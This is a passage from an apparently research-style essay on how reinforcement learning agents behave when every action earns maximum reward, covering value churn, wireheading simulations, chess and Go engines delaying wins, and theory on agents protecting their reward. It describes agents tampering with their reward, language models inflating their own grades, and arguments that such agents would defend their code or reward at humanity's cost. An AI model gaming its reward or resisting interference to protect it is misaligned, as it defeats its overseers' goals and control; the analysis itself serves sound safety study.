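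Suppose two runs on the tied two-button machine end with slightly different errors. One estimates 100.02 for left and 100 for right, and the other has the figures reversed. Under a greedy policy, they would always press opposite buttons. Under a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.2, ten times the gap between the two estimates, the first would press left 52.5% of the time and the second 47.5%. They would then behave almost identically, because both would choose almost at random.

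An agent in training usually has no access to other runs, so Hussing and colleagues train two value networks within each run and use the disagreement between them as a substitute for disagreement between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks with continuous actions, their method reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude. It also cut the variation in return by around half, but slowed learning modestly. The tasks still had better and worse actions, so the experiments do not show how much of the original divergence came from ties.

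### When the reward stops varying

In all these experiments, the agents kept encountering states where some actions were better than others. Learning about those states disturbed the value estimates for other states, including those where actions were tied. An agent that always receives the maximum reward has no real differences between actions to learn, so its churn could change differently over time.

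An approximation from Tang and Berseth indicates what to expect. When a network learns from one state and action, the estimate for another changes by roughly

step size × overlap × (target − current estimate).

The last factor is the error in the estimate that the network is correcting. The overlap measures how strongly a correction to one estimate carries over to the other. If every action pays 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and all the estimates currently equal Q, the error is

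1 + 0.99Q − Q = 0.01 × (100 − Q).

The error is 0.5 when the estimates are at 50, 0.01 when they are at 99 and zero at the ceiling. Churn could be considerable while the estimates climb, since uneven overlaps would raise some actions faster than others. Churn should fade as the estimates approach 100, leaving the agent with whatever ranking of actions it had at the end. In practice the decline may be slow, because common optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each adjustment by a running measure of its recent size and so can keep making sizable changes even when the errors are small.

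Two of the Atari runs came close to a constant reward by accident. In Freeway, the player earns points only by getting a chicken across a road. Of the three Double DQN runs that Schaul and colleagues plotted, one learned to do this well, while the other two collapsed to a score of zero and had much lower churn. Those two received the same reward at every step, though it was the minimum rather than the maximum. The formula gives the same fading errors, with the estimates settling at 0 instead of 100. Two failed runs are weak evidence, and the actions were not truly tied, because crossing the road would still have earned points.

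R2D2's results in Skiing suggest another way a saturated agent might behave. Between any two versions of the network compared, the greedy action had changed either in all of the 2,560 sampled states or in none of them. The researchers infer that the estimated values hardly depended on the state. This was a failure of learning, since the agent never learned to play well. For an agent that earns maximum reward everywhere, however, values that ignore the state would be correct. Such an agent could prefer the same action in every state and then switch to another everywhere at once. In the corridor with reward in every cell, it might walk to the left end and push against the wall until an update changed its preference, then stay where it was or walk all the way to the right.

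## Simulated agents that gain control of their own reward

The failed Freeway runs had a constant reward by accident. Other researchers have deliberately created something similar, in simulations where an agent can reach a place or take an action that sets its reward high. Most of them wanted to know whether the agent would do this, and they say much less about what it did next. In some simulations, the agent can lose the reward by acting differently, so its actions still differ in value and it isn't saturated.

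Several of these experiments ran in AIXIjs, a program that simulates simplified versions of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans optimally with unlimited computing power. John Aslanides described the program in the thesis *AIXIjs* (2017). *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) later added new ways for AIXIjs agents to tamper with their reward.

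| Study | Agent | How it captures reward | Does every action then earn the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Q-learning | Stands on a tile with a faulty reward reading | No, only staying does |
| *AIXIjs* | Planner modeled on AIXI | Steps on a tile that alters its sensors | Yes |
| Majha and colleagues | Planner modeled on AIXI | Steps on one of four kinds of tile | Yes, unless moving still carries a cost |
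| Metoyer | Learner of action probabilities | Takes an action that resets its needs | No, the task still pays more |
| Africa and Ting | Language model | Grades its own answers | Only with a top grade, but then any answer does |

### Reward that depends on staying put

Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed the agent a reward of 1 although its true reward was 0. Depending on the test, one, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. The discount factor was 0.9, so the highest total discounted reward the agent could observe was 10.

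A Q-learning agent that explored on 10% of its steps spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. After a million steps, its observed reward averaged about 0.92 and its true reward at most 0.03. Metoyer mentions a similar result from 2026, in which Hilda Osei's deep Q-network exploited a cheap sensor to get nearly the maximum reward and never achieved its real objective.

The agent on the faulty tile stayed there because it preferred to. If each reward comes with the tile the agent reaches, then

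stay: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

step onto an empty tile and come back: 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1.

The gap of 0.9 is 9% of the ceiling, which is large enough to learn easily. The measured reward fits this explanation, since an agent that always chose to stay, and came straight back whenever a random step took it off the tile, would average about 0.93.

Everitt and colleagues also tested a *quantilizing* agent, which explores the whole grid, picks a random tile whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. It treats all tiles above the threshold as tied, even when their rewards differ. With four goal tiles and one faulty one, it should choose a goal tile four times out of five and average 0.72 in true reward. With a threshold of 0.2, it averaged 0.74. With only one goal tile, it should have averaged 0.45, but the results ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 depending on the threshold, even though every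 threshold admitted the same two tiles.

Random choice helps here because real goals outnumber faulty tiles. Another of their examples reverses the proportions. An uncorrupted state gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99, and a corrupt state appears to give 1. One action leads to the uncorrupted state and all the others lead to the corrupt one. With ten actions, an agent that chooses almost at random because the values are so close spends about 90% of its time in the corrupt state. The observed rewards differ by only 0.01, but nearly all the true reward depends on which state the agent is in.

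### Reward that follows the agent

The wireheading demonstration in *AIXIjs* comes much closer to a true tie. An agent searches a maze for a reward dispenser. It estimates action values by simulating possible futures up to six steps ahead, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A blue tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. As soon as the tile came within six steps, the agent stopped searching for the dispenser and headed straight for the tile.

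From then on, the agent received the maximum reward wherever it went. According to a caption in the thesis, it "now loses interest in doing anything useful, as every action is bliss". This is an interpretation, since the thesis doesn't report the agent's later moves, and the agent may well have kept moving. The program still had to return one of five actions at every step. With enough simulated futures, its planner approaches the optimal policy, but once every action earns the maximum reward, every policy is optimal, so more planning would not determine which action the agent takes.

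The same thesis does describe an agent that never moves, but for a different reason. The agent began nearly certain that the neighboring squares were traps, which would bring a penalty of 5 per step forever, while the penalty for waiting was only 1. It stayed in a corner for the whole simulation, so it never found out that there were no traps.

Majha and colleagues tested four versions of the blue tile. The first fixes the reward signal at its maximum, as in the original demonstration, and the second rewrites the reward function so that every state earns the maximum. The other two make every location look like a dispenser, one by replacing the agent's observations and the other by rewriting the process that produces them. The agents did not always notice the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it.

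The paper reports only that the agents captured the reward. It illustrates the first version with a gold tile that follows the agent, which suggests that the agent kept moving, but it doesn't describe the agent's path. Moving normally carries a small penalty in these mazes, and the paper doesn't state whether that penalty remains in the two versions that change only what the agent sees. If it does, an agent that stood still would be avoiding that penalty.

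### Capturing part of the reward

Metoyer gave agents three needs, each measured by a number between 0 and 1 that grew over time. The *drive* was the sum of their squares, and an agent earned a reward equal to any fall in the drive. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75. A reset action set all three needs to zero. The agent could also earn a separate reward of up to 1 by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal.

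The first reset earns a reward equal to the drive at that moment. Later resets only recover what the agent has lost as its needs grew again, so needs can never contribute more than 0.75 in total. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, the drive reaches only about 0.006 seven steps after a reset. An agent that resets its needs regularly has almost nothing more to gain from them, but the task is still worth nearly 1.

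Metoyer trained the agents with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common method that adjusts action probabilities directly. With the reset action available, they solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They earned a discounted return of about 0.7, whereas an agent that reset its needs and then solved the task could have earned at least 1.46.

The agents remained active. Depending on the settings, they found and took the key in 73–92% of episodes, but opened the door in only about one episode in six or seven. Their episodes usually ran close to the limit of 640 steps. They chose the reset on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when needs grew faster. Choosing actions uniformly at random would select it on 14% of steps.

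This resembles false saturation, because the actions differed materially in value but the learner did not act on the difference. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, mostly by chance, but few learned to do so reliably. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that nearly random behavior already collects most of the 0.75, and that the frequent small rewards for resetting drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, the agent did the task again in all 20 runs.

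The training method may also have contributed to the randomness. PPO usually includes a term that rewards varied choices, and Metoyer did not test how the strength of this term affected the result. If all actions were equally good, the term would push the agent towards choosing them equally often. A greedy agent that compares action values has no such term, so it could behave very differently.

Africa and Ting trained language models that wrote an answer and then graded it, with the grade serving as the reward. A top grade earns 1 whatever the answer says, so the reward differs between grades but not between answers given the same grade. On a summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward measured accuracy instead. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of arithmetic questions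 correctly.

Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat high grades and good answers as rewards that add together. In this experiment, however, a correct answer earned nothing extra. Mistral could probably do single-digit arithmetic before the experiment, and the training may not have removed that ability.

This is plausible because the training method strengthens a response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a running average of past rewards. Suppose the average is 0.5 when the reward reaches 1 and stays there. If the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the excess falls below 0.05 after 22 rounds. After that, training has little effect on the responses, whether they are good or bad.

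### No reason to act

The caption in *AIXIjs* states that a wireheaded agent has no reason to do anything more. This is true only if all actions are tied, meaning the reward stays at its maximum whatever the agent does, with no upkeep and no risk of losing it.

The main weakness of the argument as a prediction of behavior is that an agent with nothing to gain from continuing has nothing to gain from stopping either. A small penalty for effort would give it a reason to stop, but then its actions would no longer all appear to earn the same reward.

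The assumption of permanence is also hard to satisfy. In the maze, nothing could repair the altered sensors or switch the agent off. Outside a simulation, people might do both, and some of the agent's actions would make this less likely than others. An agent that could predict these differences would no longer expect the same reward from every action.

### Protecting the reward

Ring and Orseau (2011) analyzed this possibility in theory. They gave idealized agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent change its own inputs, and placed each agent's code in the environment, where other processes could alter it. They concluded that under reasonable circumstances a reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive, meaning keep its code intact.

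A simple version shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives itself a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, and receives 0 forever once something damages it. Its expected return is then

P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …,

where Pₜ is the probability that the code is still intact after t steps. Nothing else about its behavior affects the sum, so the policy with the highest return is the one that best preserves the code, giving more weight to the near future.

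Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from an agent's uncertainty about what its reward means. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent could learn that its reward is either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two are the same until something comes between the box and the camera. An agent that favors the second explanation can get the maximum reward by putting a 1 in front of the camera.

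An agent that controls its reward by showing its camera a false number can still lose reward if someone removes that number. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect such an agent to build a fortress around its camera. They argue in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

The protective view therefore assumes that the actions are not tied, because some keep the reward safer than others. The size of this difference depends on the remaining risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, reducing a constant risk of permanent loss from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the agent's value from about 50 to 91. Reducing it from 0.01% to 0.001% raises the value only from 99.0 to 99.9. Each further reduction adds less value, so a well-protected agent's actions are nearly tied.

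The idealized agents in these arguments calculate values exactly, so even the smallest gap between the values of two actions is enough to determine their choice. A learned value function, however, may rank protecting the reward below neglecting it, as in the earlier example of the source that needs upkeep. An agent that has never lost its reward also has no examples of that loss to learn from. This is the strongest objection to applying the protective view to ordinary value-based learners. It is weaker for an agent with a good model of the world, which could foresee a threat it has never met.

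Even a planner may miss a threat if it doesn't look far enough ahead. An agent that considers only the next six steps, like the one in the maze, would rate its actions exactly equally if neglecting the threat could do no harm before the seventh. Cohen and colleagues discuss *myopia*, limiting how far ahead an agent looks, as one way to prevent reward tampering, though they have concerns about it.

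None of the simulations tested whether an agent would defend its reward, because none included a threat to it. Metoyer's agents came closest. They reset their needs more often when the needs grew back faster, which is a kind of upkeep, but they could never lose the ability to reset them.

### Carrying on as before

Alex Turner, in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), questions an assumption behind both views, that a trained agent pursues reward as its goal. Turner argues that reward acts during training by strengthening the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for collecting trash may therefore come to care about trash, or just develop a habit of collecting it, without valuing the reward signal. It might keep collecting trash even if someone fixed its reward at the maximum.

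A value-based learner can still behave this way, even though it explicitly estimates future reward. Suppose the left button has given a reward of 0.5 and the right button has given nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, their values are 50 and 49.5. After capture, both buttons give 1. A greedy tabular learner keeps pressing left, and each press raises its estimate of left's value. It never presses right, so capture strengthens its existing preference for left even though the buttons are now equally good.

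Here the rewards are truly tied, but the agent's estimates of them still differ. The habit can last indefinitely if the agent never explores or has stopped learning. Otherwise, exploration gradually weakens it. Under false saturation, a habit learned from accurate estimates could even be useful, because the agent might keep taking a better action that its current estimates no longer favor.

Planning agents are the clearest counterexample to the idea that an agent keeps up its old behavior when that behavior earns no extra reward. The agent in *AIXIjs* recalculates its values from a model as its situation changes, and it stopped searching for the dispenser as soon as it predicted a larger reward. Mistral, in contrast, kept giving correct arithmetic answers that earned it no extra reward.

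Neither experiment tests what a value-based learner would do when every action appears to earn maximum reward. Metoyer's agents had the reset action from the start of training, and the Q-learning agents had no established routine before they met the faulty tile. A direct test would first train such an agent on a task with accurate rewards, then fix its reward at the maximum and record its actions, once with learning off and once with learning on.

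## How chess and Go programs play when every move wins

Chess and Go programs come close to saturation in many of the games they win, because many different moves lead to victory once a program is far enough ahead. If the program learned only from winning and losing, its reward gives it no reason to prefer one of these moves. Computers have solved the simplest chess endings exactly, so researchers can check which moves in them really win.

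### Winning by half a point

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a human world champion at Go. Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and the player with more points wins. AlphaGo learned from the result of each game, not the score, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way, so a checkmate on move 200 earned the same reward as one on move 30.

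If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the value of a move is the probability of winning after it. The only reward comes at the end of the game and these programs don't discount it, so the maximum value is 1. Every move that preserves a certain win has the same true value of 1, no matter how many points it gives away or how long it delays the end.

A program's estimates may fall slightly short of 1, but they are still very close together. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, model the probability of winning a game of Go as

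1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead)),

where the lead is the expected margin in points and β (beta) is higher when the score is more settled. With β = 1, going from one point ahead to one point behind lowers the probability of winning from 73% to 27%. Going from ten points ahead to eight lowers it only from 99.995% to 99.966%. The same two points cost 46 percentage points in the close game and 0.03 in the won one.

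Near the end of a game, β is around 10. The sigmoid then saturates, so leads of 2.5 and 3.5 points both give a win probability that rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Points given away in Go

AlphaGo was known for wasting points in the endgame. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) cite moves 210 and 214 of one of its games as examples, and attribute the habit to a reward that depends only on winning. Commentary on AlphaGo's games against itself describes leads of 1.5 or 2.5 points that shrank to half a point, the smallest possible margin, over the last 20 moves or so. According to this commentary, giving up those points did not make the win any safer, which would have been a sensible reason to do it.

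In the 2019 study, Morandin and colleagues measured this behavior on a small 9×9 board. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Leela Zero won all 200 games it played as White against a weaker network. Their own program, SAI, which can aim for a high score, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent.

Two strong amateur players then assessed 20 randomly chosen wins by each program, without knowing which program had played which game. They estimated the final scores and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner.

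| | Leela Zero | SAI, aiming for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Games with no suboptimal moves | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The difference in margin was similar in the 32 games that both assessors felt able to score reliably, with 6.0 points for Leela Zero and 15.0 for the other program. Lack of skill does not explain Leela Zero's smaller margins. The conference version of *SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, reports that Leela Zero won 359 of the 400 games between the two programs.

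SAI also played suboptimal moves when its developers turned off its preference for high scores. They did this for two matches against people in May 2019, because they only cared about winning. SAI won all three games against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo, although they suspect that its moves in the first game became suboptimal once it was well ahead. Against Oh Chimin, an amateur of professional strength, SAI won the first game by only 2.5 points. It probably could have won by more, because it then won three of the next four games while giving him a head start of two to six points.

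### Using the score to separate winning moves

Rewarding the program for its final margin, the obvious remedy, can make it play worse. Suppose one move guarantees a win by half a point, while another gives a 10% chance of winning by 100 points and a 90% chance of losing by one. The average margin is 0.5 points for the first move and 9.1 for the second. A program that maximized the average margin would choose the second move and lose nine games out of ten.

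SAI instead estimates its chance of winning if it had to give up some of its lead. Suppose it is ten points ahead, β is 1, and it must choose between a move that keeps the whole lead and one that wastes two points. The actual probabilities of winning differ by only 0.0003. With ten points deducted from its score, they would be 50% and 12%. SAI averages the probabilities over every deduction from zero to ten points, so that it doesn't rely on a single one. The averages are 0.93 and 0.79, a gap almost 500 times the original one.

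A parameter λ (lambda) sets how large the deductions can be. With λ = 1, the largest deduction would make the game even. With λ = 0.5, it would bring the probability of winning halfway from its actual value to 50%. A more aggressive setting leaves out the smaller deductions. The researchers tested these settings on three strong SAI networks, each playing White against both a much weaker network and itself. In the tests below, a network used these imagined deductions only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50%.

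| Preference for a high score | Wins against weaker network | Average margin when winning | Wins against itself | Average margin when winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 | 64.2% | 17.5 |
| λ = 1 | 95.5% | 24.2 | 60.8% | 18.7 |
| λ = 1, without the smaller deductions | 90.7% | 36.2 | 52.5% | 22.4 |

This is better evidence than the comparison with Leela Zero, because the networks are the same in every row. Against the weaker opponent, the mildest setting added ten points to the average margin without a measurable loss of wins. Those points were also available under the original objective, but it did not reward taking them. Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered the win rate by five percentage points. Many moves in those games were therefore not truly tied, since playing for a larger margin made losing more likely.

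KataGo, another open-source Go program, also uses the score to choose between moves. According to Morandin and colleagues, it maximizes a weighted sum of its probability of winning and the average of a nonlinear function of the score. When several moves have the same probability of winning, the score term alone determines their order. If the function levels off at large margins, the program has little to gain by risking a win for an enormous score.

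The same problem occurs when a program is losing badly, because its estimates for all moves are then near 0. In one test, SAI gave a weaker opponent a two-stone head start, with some points in return. Two of the three networks won less than 5% of these games. When SAI chose moves as if the deficit were smaller (λ = 0.5), those two networks won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, and results at other handicaps were inconsistent. For the two networks that improved, moves with nearly equal estimates seem to have differed in their real chance of recovery.

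### Long wins in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's design. It became known for long delays in won games, which some users call "trolling". In one game posted to a forum in June 2020, Lc0 had an overwhelming position against the rival program Stockfish after 30 moves, then took more than 180 further moves to deliver checkmate. When the user who posted it had Stockfish play on from move 31 instead, Stockfish gave checkmate on move 52. This single game was posted because the delay was so striking, so it doesn't show how common such delays were.

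A user, Su, had already suggested in *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* (2019) that Leela Chess Zero gave every winning line the same value, and proposed breaking the tie with a tiny bonus for shorter lines. The developers later adopted a related idea. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced support for a "moves left" output, with which a network predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped this would shorten wins and reduce "shuffling", moving pieces around without making progress.

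Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* explains how the program uses the prediction. Its estimates, written Q, run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Once Q is above 0.80, moves that should shorten the game receive a bonus:

bonus = (slope × moves saved, up to 0.03) × (1.65Q − 0.65Q²).

The second bracket equals 1 when a win is certain. In lost positions, the program favors longer games. The documentation gives the default slope as 0.00, probably because of rounding, while Leela Chess Zero's published settings for one tournament use 0.0027. At that slope, a move expected to end the game ten moves sooner gains 0.027. By the 2e condition, this decides between equally good moves if the errors in Q are below 0.0135.

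The bonus can also outweigh a small but real difference in Q. Suppose a slow line always wins, so its Q is 1, while a fast line loses 1% of the time, so its Q is 0.98. If the fast line saves at least 11 moves, its bonus of about 0.03 exceeds the 0.02 difference, and the program scores the riskier line higher. The low cap and the threshold of 0.80 limit this risk.

In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), Brian Richardson wrote that the moves-left output did not seem to make Lc0 stronger but did tend to reduce trolling (delaying a win). One would expect this if the delays were mostly choices between equally good moves, since changing those choices would shorten games without changing who won.

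Lc0 still uses the mechanism. NewReleases' *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1*, a copy of release notes from 2025, lists a fix to the moves-left output in one of the program's interfaces to neural network software. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), a repost of a progress report from April, covers faster search and new training code but mentions no change to play in won endgames. Current versions should therefore finish won games faster than the program did in early 2020, but there seem to be no published measurements of how much faster.

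### Why a winning move need not bring the win closer

Better estimates alone would not solve this problem. Chess endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, have exact solutions in databases called *endgame tablebases*. Suppose a program looks up whether each position is won, drawn or lost, and always chooses a move that keeps the position won. It may still never win. With a king and rook against a lone king, for example, it could move the rook back and forth between two safe squares, keeping the position won but making no progress towards checkmate.

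The cause is the difference between a single lapse and a habit, which also explains why neglecting the reward source lost so much reward. The action value of a delaying move assumes perfect play afterwards, so it is still 1, and the action gap is zero. But a program that always delays never receives the reward, so the value of always delaying is 0. The earlier formula for the loss from a habit gives 0/0 here, because there is no discounting and the position is certain to recur.

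Discounting would break the tie between faster and slower wins. If each move of delay multiplied the value of a win by 0.99, a win in ten moves would be worth 0.904 and a win in twelve 0.886, so the program would choose the faster win. Discounting would not make a saturated agent hurry, because the agent receives the full reward at every step while it delays.

Tablebases can also record how far away a win is. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis, lists several measures, all counted in *plies*, or moves by one player:

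| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Depth to mate | Plies until checkmate, if the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser resists as long as possible |
| Depth to zeroing | Plies until a capture or pawn move |
| Depth to conversion | Plies until a capture or promotion changes the pieces on the board |

If a position is 21 plies from mate, one winning move might leave mate 20 plies away and another 24. Both moves have a value of 1, but a program that always chooses the move with the lowest depth to mate must eventually reach checkmate, because the depth falls with every ply and can't fall below zero.

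A program that breaks ties at random would also win eventually if the game had no length limit. From any won position, it has some chance of choosing the fastest winning move every time until mate, and it keeps getting new chances until it succeeds. A program that always takes the first winning move on its list might never win.

The rules of chess limit delay. Under the *fifty-move rule*, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A king and rook can always force mate against a lone king within 16 moves, so a program can waste 34 moves in this ending and still win, but it may then need to play perfectly. If it searches far enough ahead, it will find that some moves now lead to a draw, so its moves no longer all have the same value.

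If pawns remain on the board, the program can move one just before the limit, which resets the count, and then delay again. The program can do this only a limited number of times, because each pawn can move at most six times and there are only so many pieces to capture, so the game must eventually end, though it can last a very long time. Delaying for 180 moves requires at least three resets.

The rule also affects which distance measure is safe to use. The fastest route to mate may include more than 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, which would allow the opponent to claim a draw. A variant of depth to zeroing accounts for the rule. Lc0 has an option, off by default, to consider only the winning moves with the shortest depth to zeroing. Its search treats repeated positions as draws, so it tends to avoid moving a piece back and forth, but it can still go through many different positions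 without making progress.

### Learned preferences as a tie-breaking rule

AlphaGo and its successors do not simply take the move with the highest estimated value. Their networks also produce a *policy*, which here means a learned preference for each move. A search then explores possible continuations, dividing its effort between moves with high estimates and moves the network prefers. Morandin and colleagues give the formula for Leela Zero. At each step, the search examines the move with the highest

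Q + c × √(N − 1) × P / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far, P is the learned preference, n is the number of times the search has examined that move, N is the total for the position, and c is a constant. The program then plays the move it has examined most often.

If every move has the same Q, the learned preferences break the tie. The search always picks the move with the highest P/(1 + n), so it ends up dividing its steps in proportion to those preferences. Suppose three moves all win and have preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After 400 steps, the search will have examined them about 200, 120 and 80 times, and the program plays the first.

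The program's preferences can also decide between moves with nearly equal estimates. With Lc0's default constant of 1.75 and 400 steps, a difference of 0.001 in Q changes the ratio of effort between two moves by only about 1%. The program would still play a move with a preference of 0.5 over one with 0.3, even if the second had a slightly higher estimate, whereas a greedy agent would choose the second.

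Training can preserve these preferences, because it adjusts the network's policy to match the share of effort each move received in earlier searches. At a true tie those shares are again roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training changes the policy little, apart from the effect of the random noise included in training games. When Lc0's developers introduced the moves-left output, they hoped that using it in training games would teach the network to prefer faster wins, even if later searches ignored the output.

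Learned preferences may also explain why Leela Zero made no suboptimal moves in 11 of the 20 games. Its reward did not penalize wasted points, but moves that gain points help win close games, and the network may have kept favoring them in won positions. A simple value-based agent has no such preferences apart from its value estimates.

### How a won game can still slip away

A won position in chess usually includes some moves that throw the win away. The program is indifferent only between moves that keep the win, and it has to tell these apart from the rest. Haque tested how well Lc0 does this by checking its moves against endgame tablebases. The tests used positions where the legal moves led to different outcomes, including every such position in nine endings with three or four pieces and 830,716 positions from a five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). A move counted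 as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Search steps per move | Error rate, three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network's preferred move) | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

With 1,600 steps of search, Lc0 made about one mistake per 230,000 four-piece positions and one per 3,600 five-piece positions. These rates depend heavily on training. In *On the Road to Perfection?* by Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), a much earlier version of the network, without search, made mistakes in about 10% of the four-piece positions.

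The tests don't measure delay, because they count any move that preserves a win as correct. A program that shuffled its pieces forever in a won position would have an error rate of zero. Haque and colleagues do not determine how often Lc0 moves further from mate or runs into the fifty-move rule.

Some of the mistakes resemble false saturation. In one four-piece position, the network valued one king move at 0.91 and another at 0.85, but the first only draws (true value 0) and the second wins (true value 1). The search kept choosing the drawing move until it had run for about 12,000 steps.

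More search can temporarily make the choice worse. In a five-piece position, the network's preferred move won, but after 36 steps the search favored a drawing move. It did not settle on a winning move again until after more than 80,000 steps. The search relies on the network's estimates for the positions it reaches, so if these are consistently wrong, looking at more positions can at first add to the error.

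Delaying moves that are perfectly safe in theory still give an imperfect program more opportunities to make such a mistake. With 400 steps per move, Lc0 threw away a win in 0.04% of the winning five-piece positions. If every move carried that risk independently, a program that took 22 moves to win would fail about 0.9% of the time, and one that took 180 would fail about 7% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because the positions in a real game are not a random sample.

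An agent whose actions are truly tied does not face this risk, because none of them can reduce its return. The chess evidence applies more closely to an agent that has to protect its reward. Like a program in a won position, it may have many harmless actions and a few that would lose it all of that reward.
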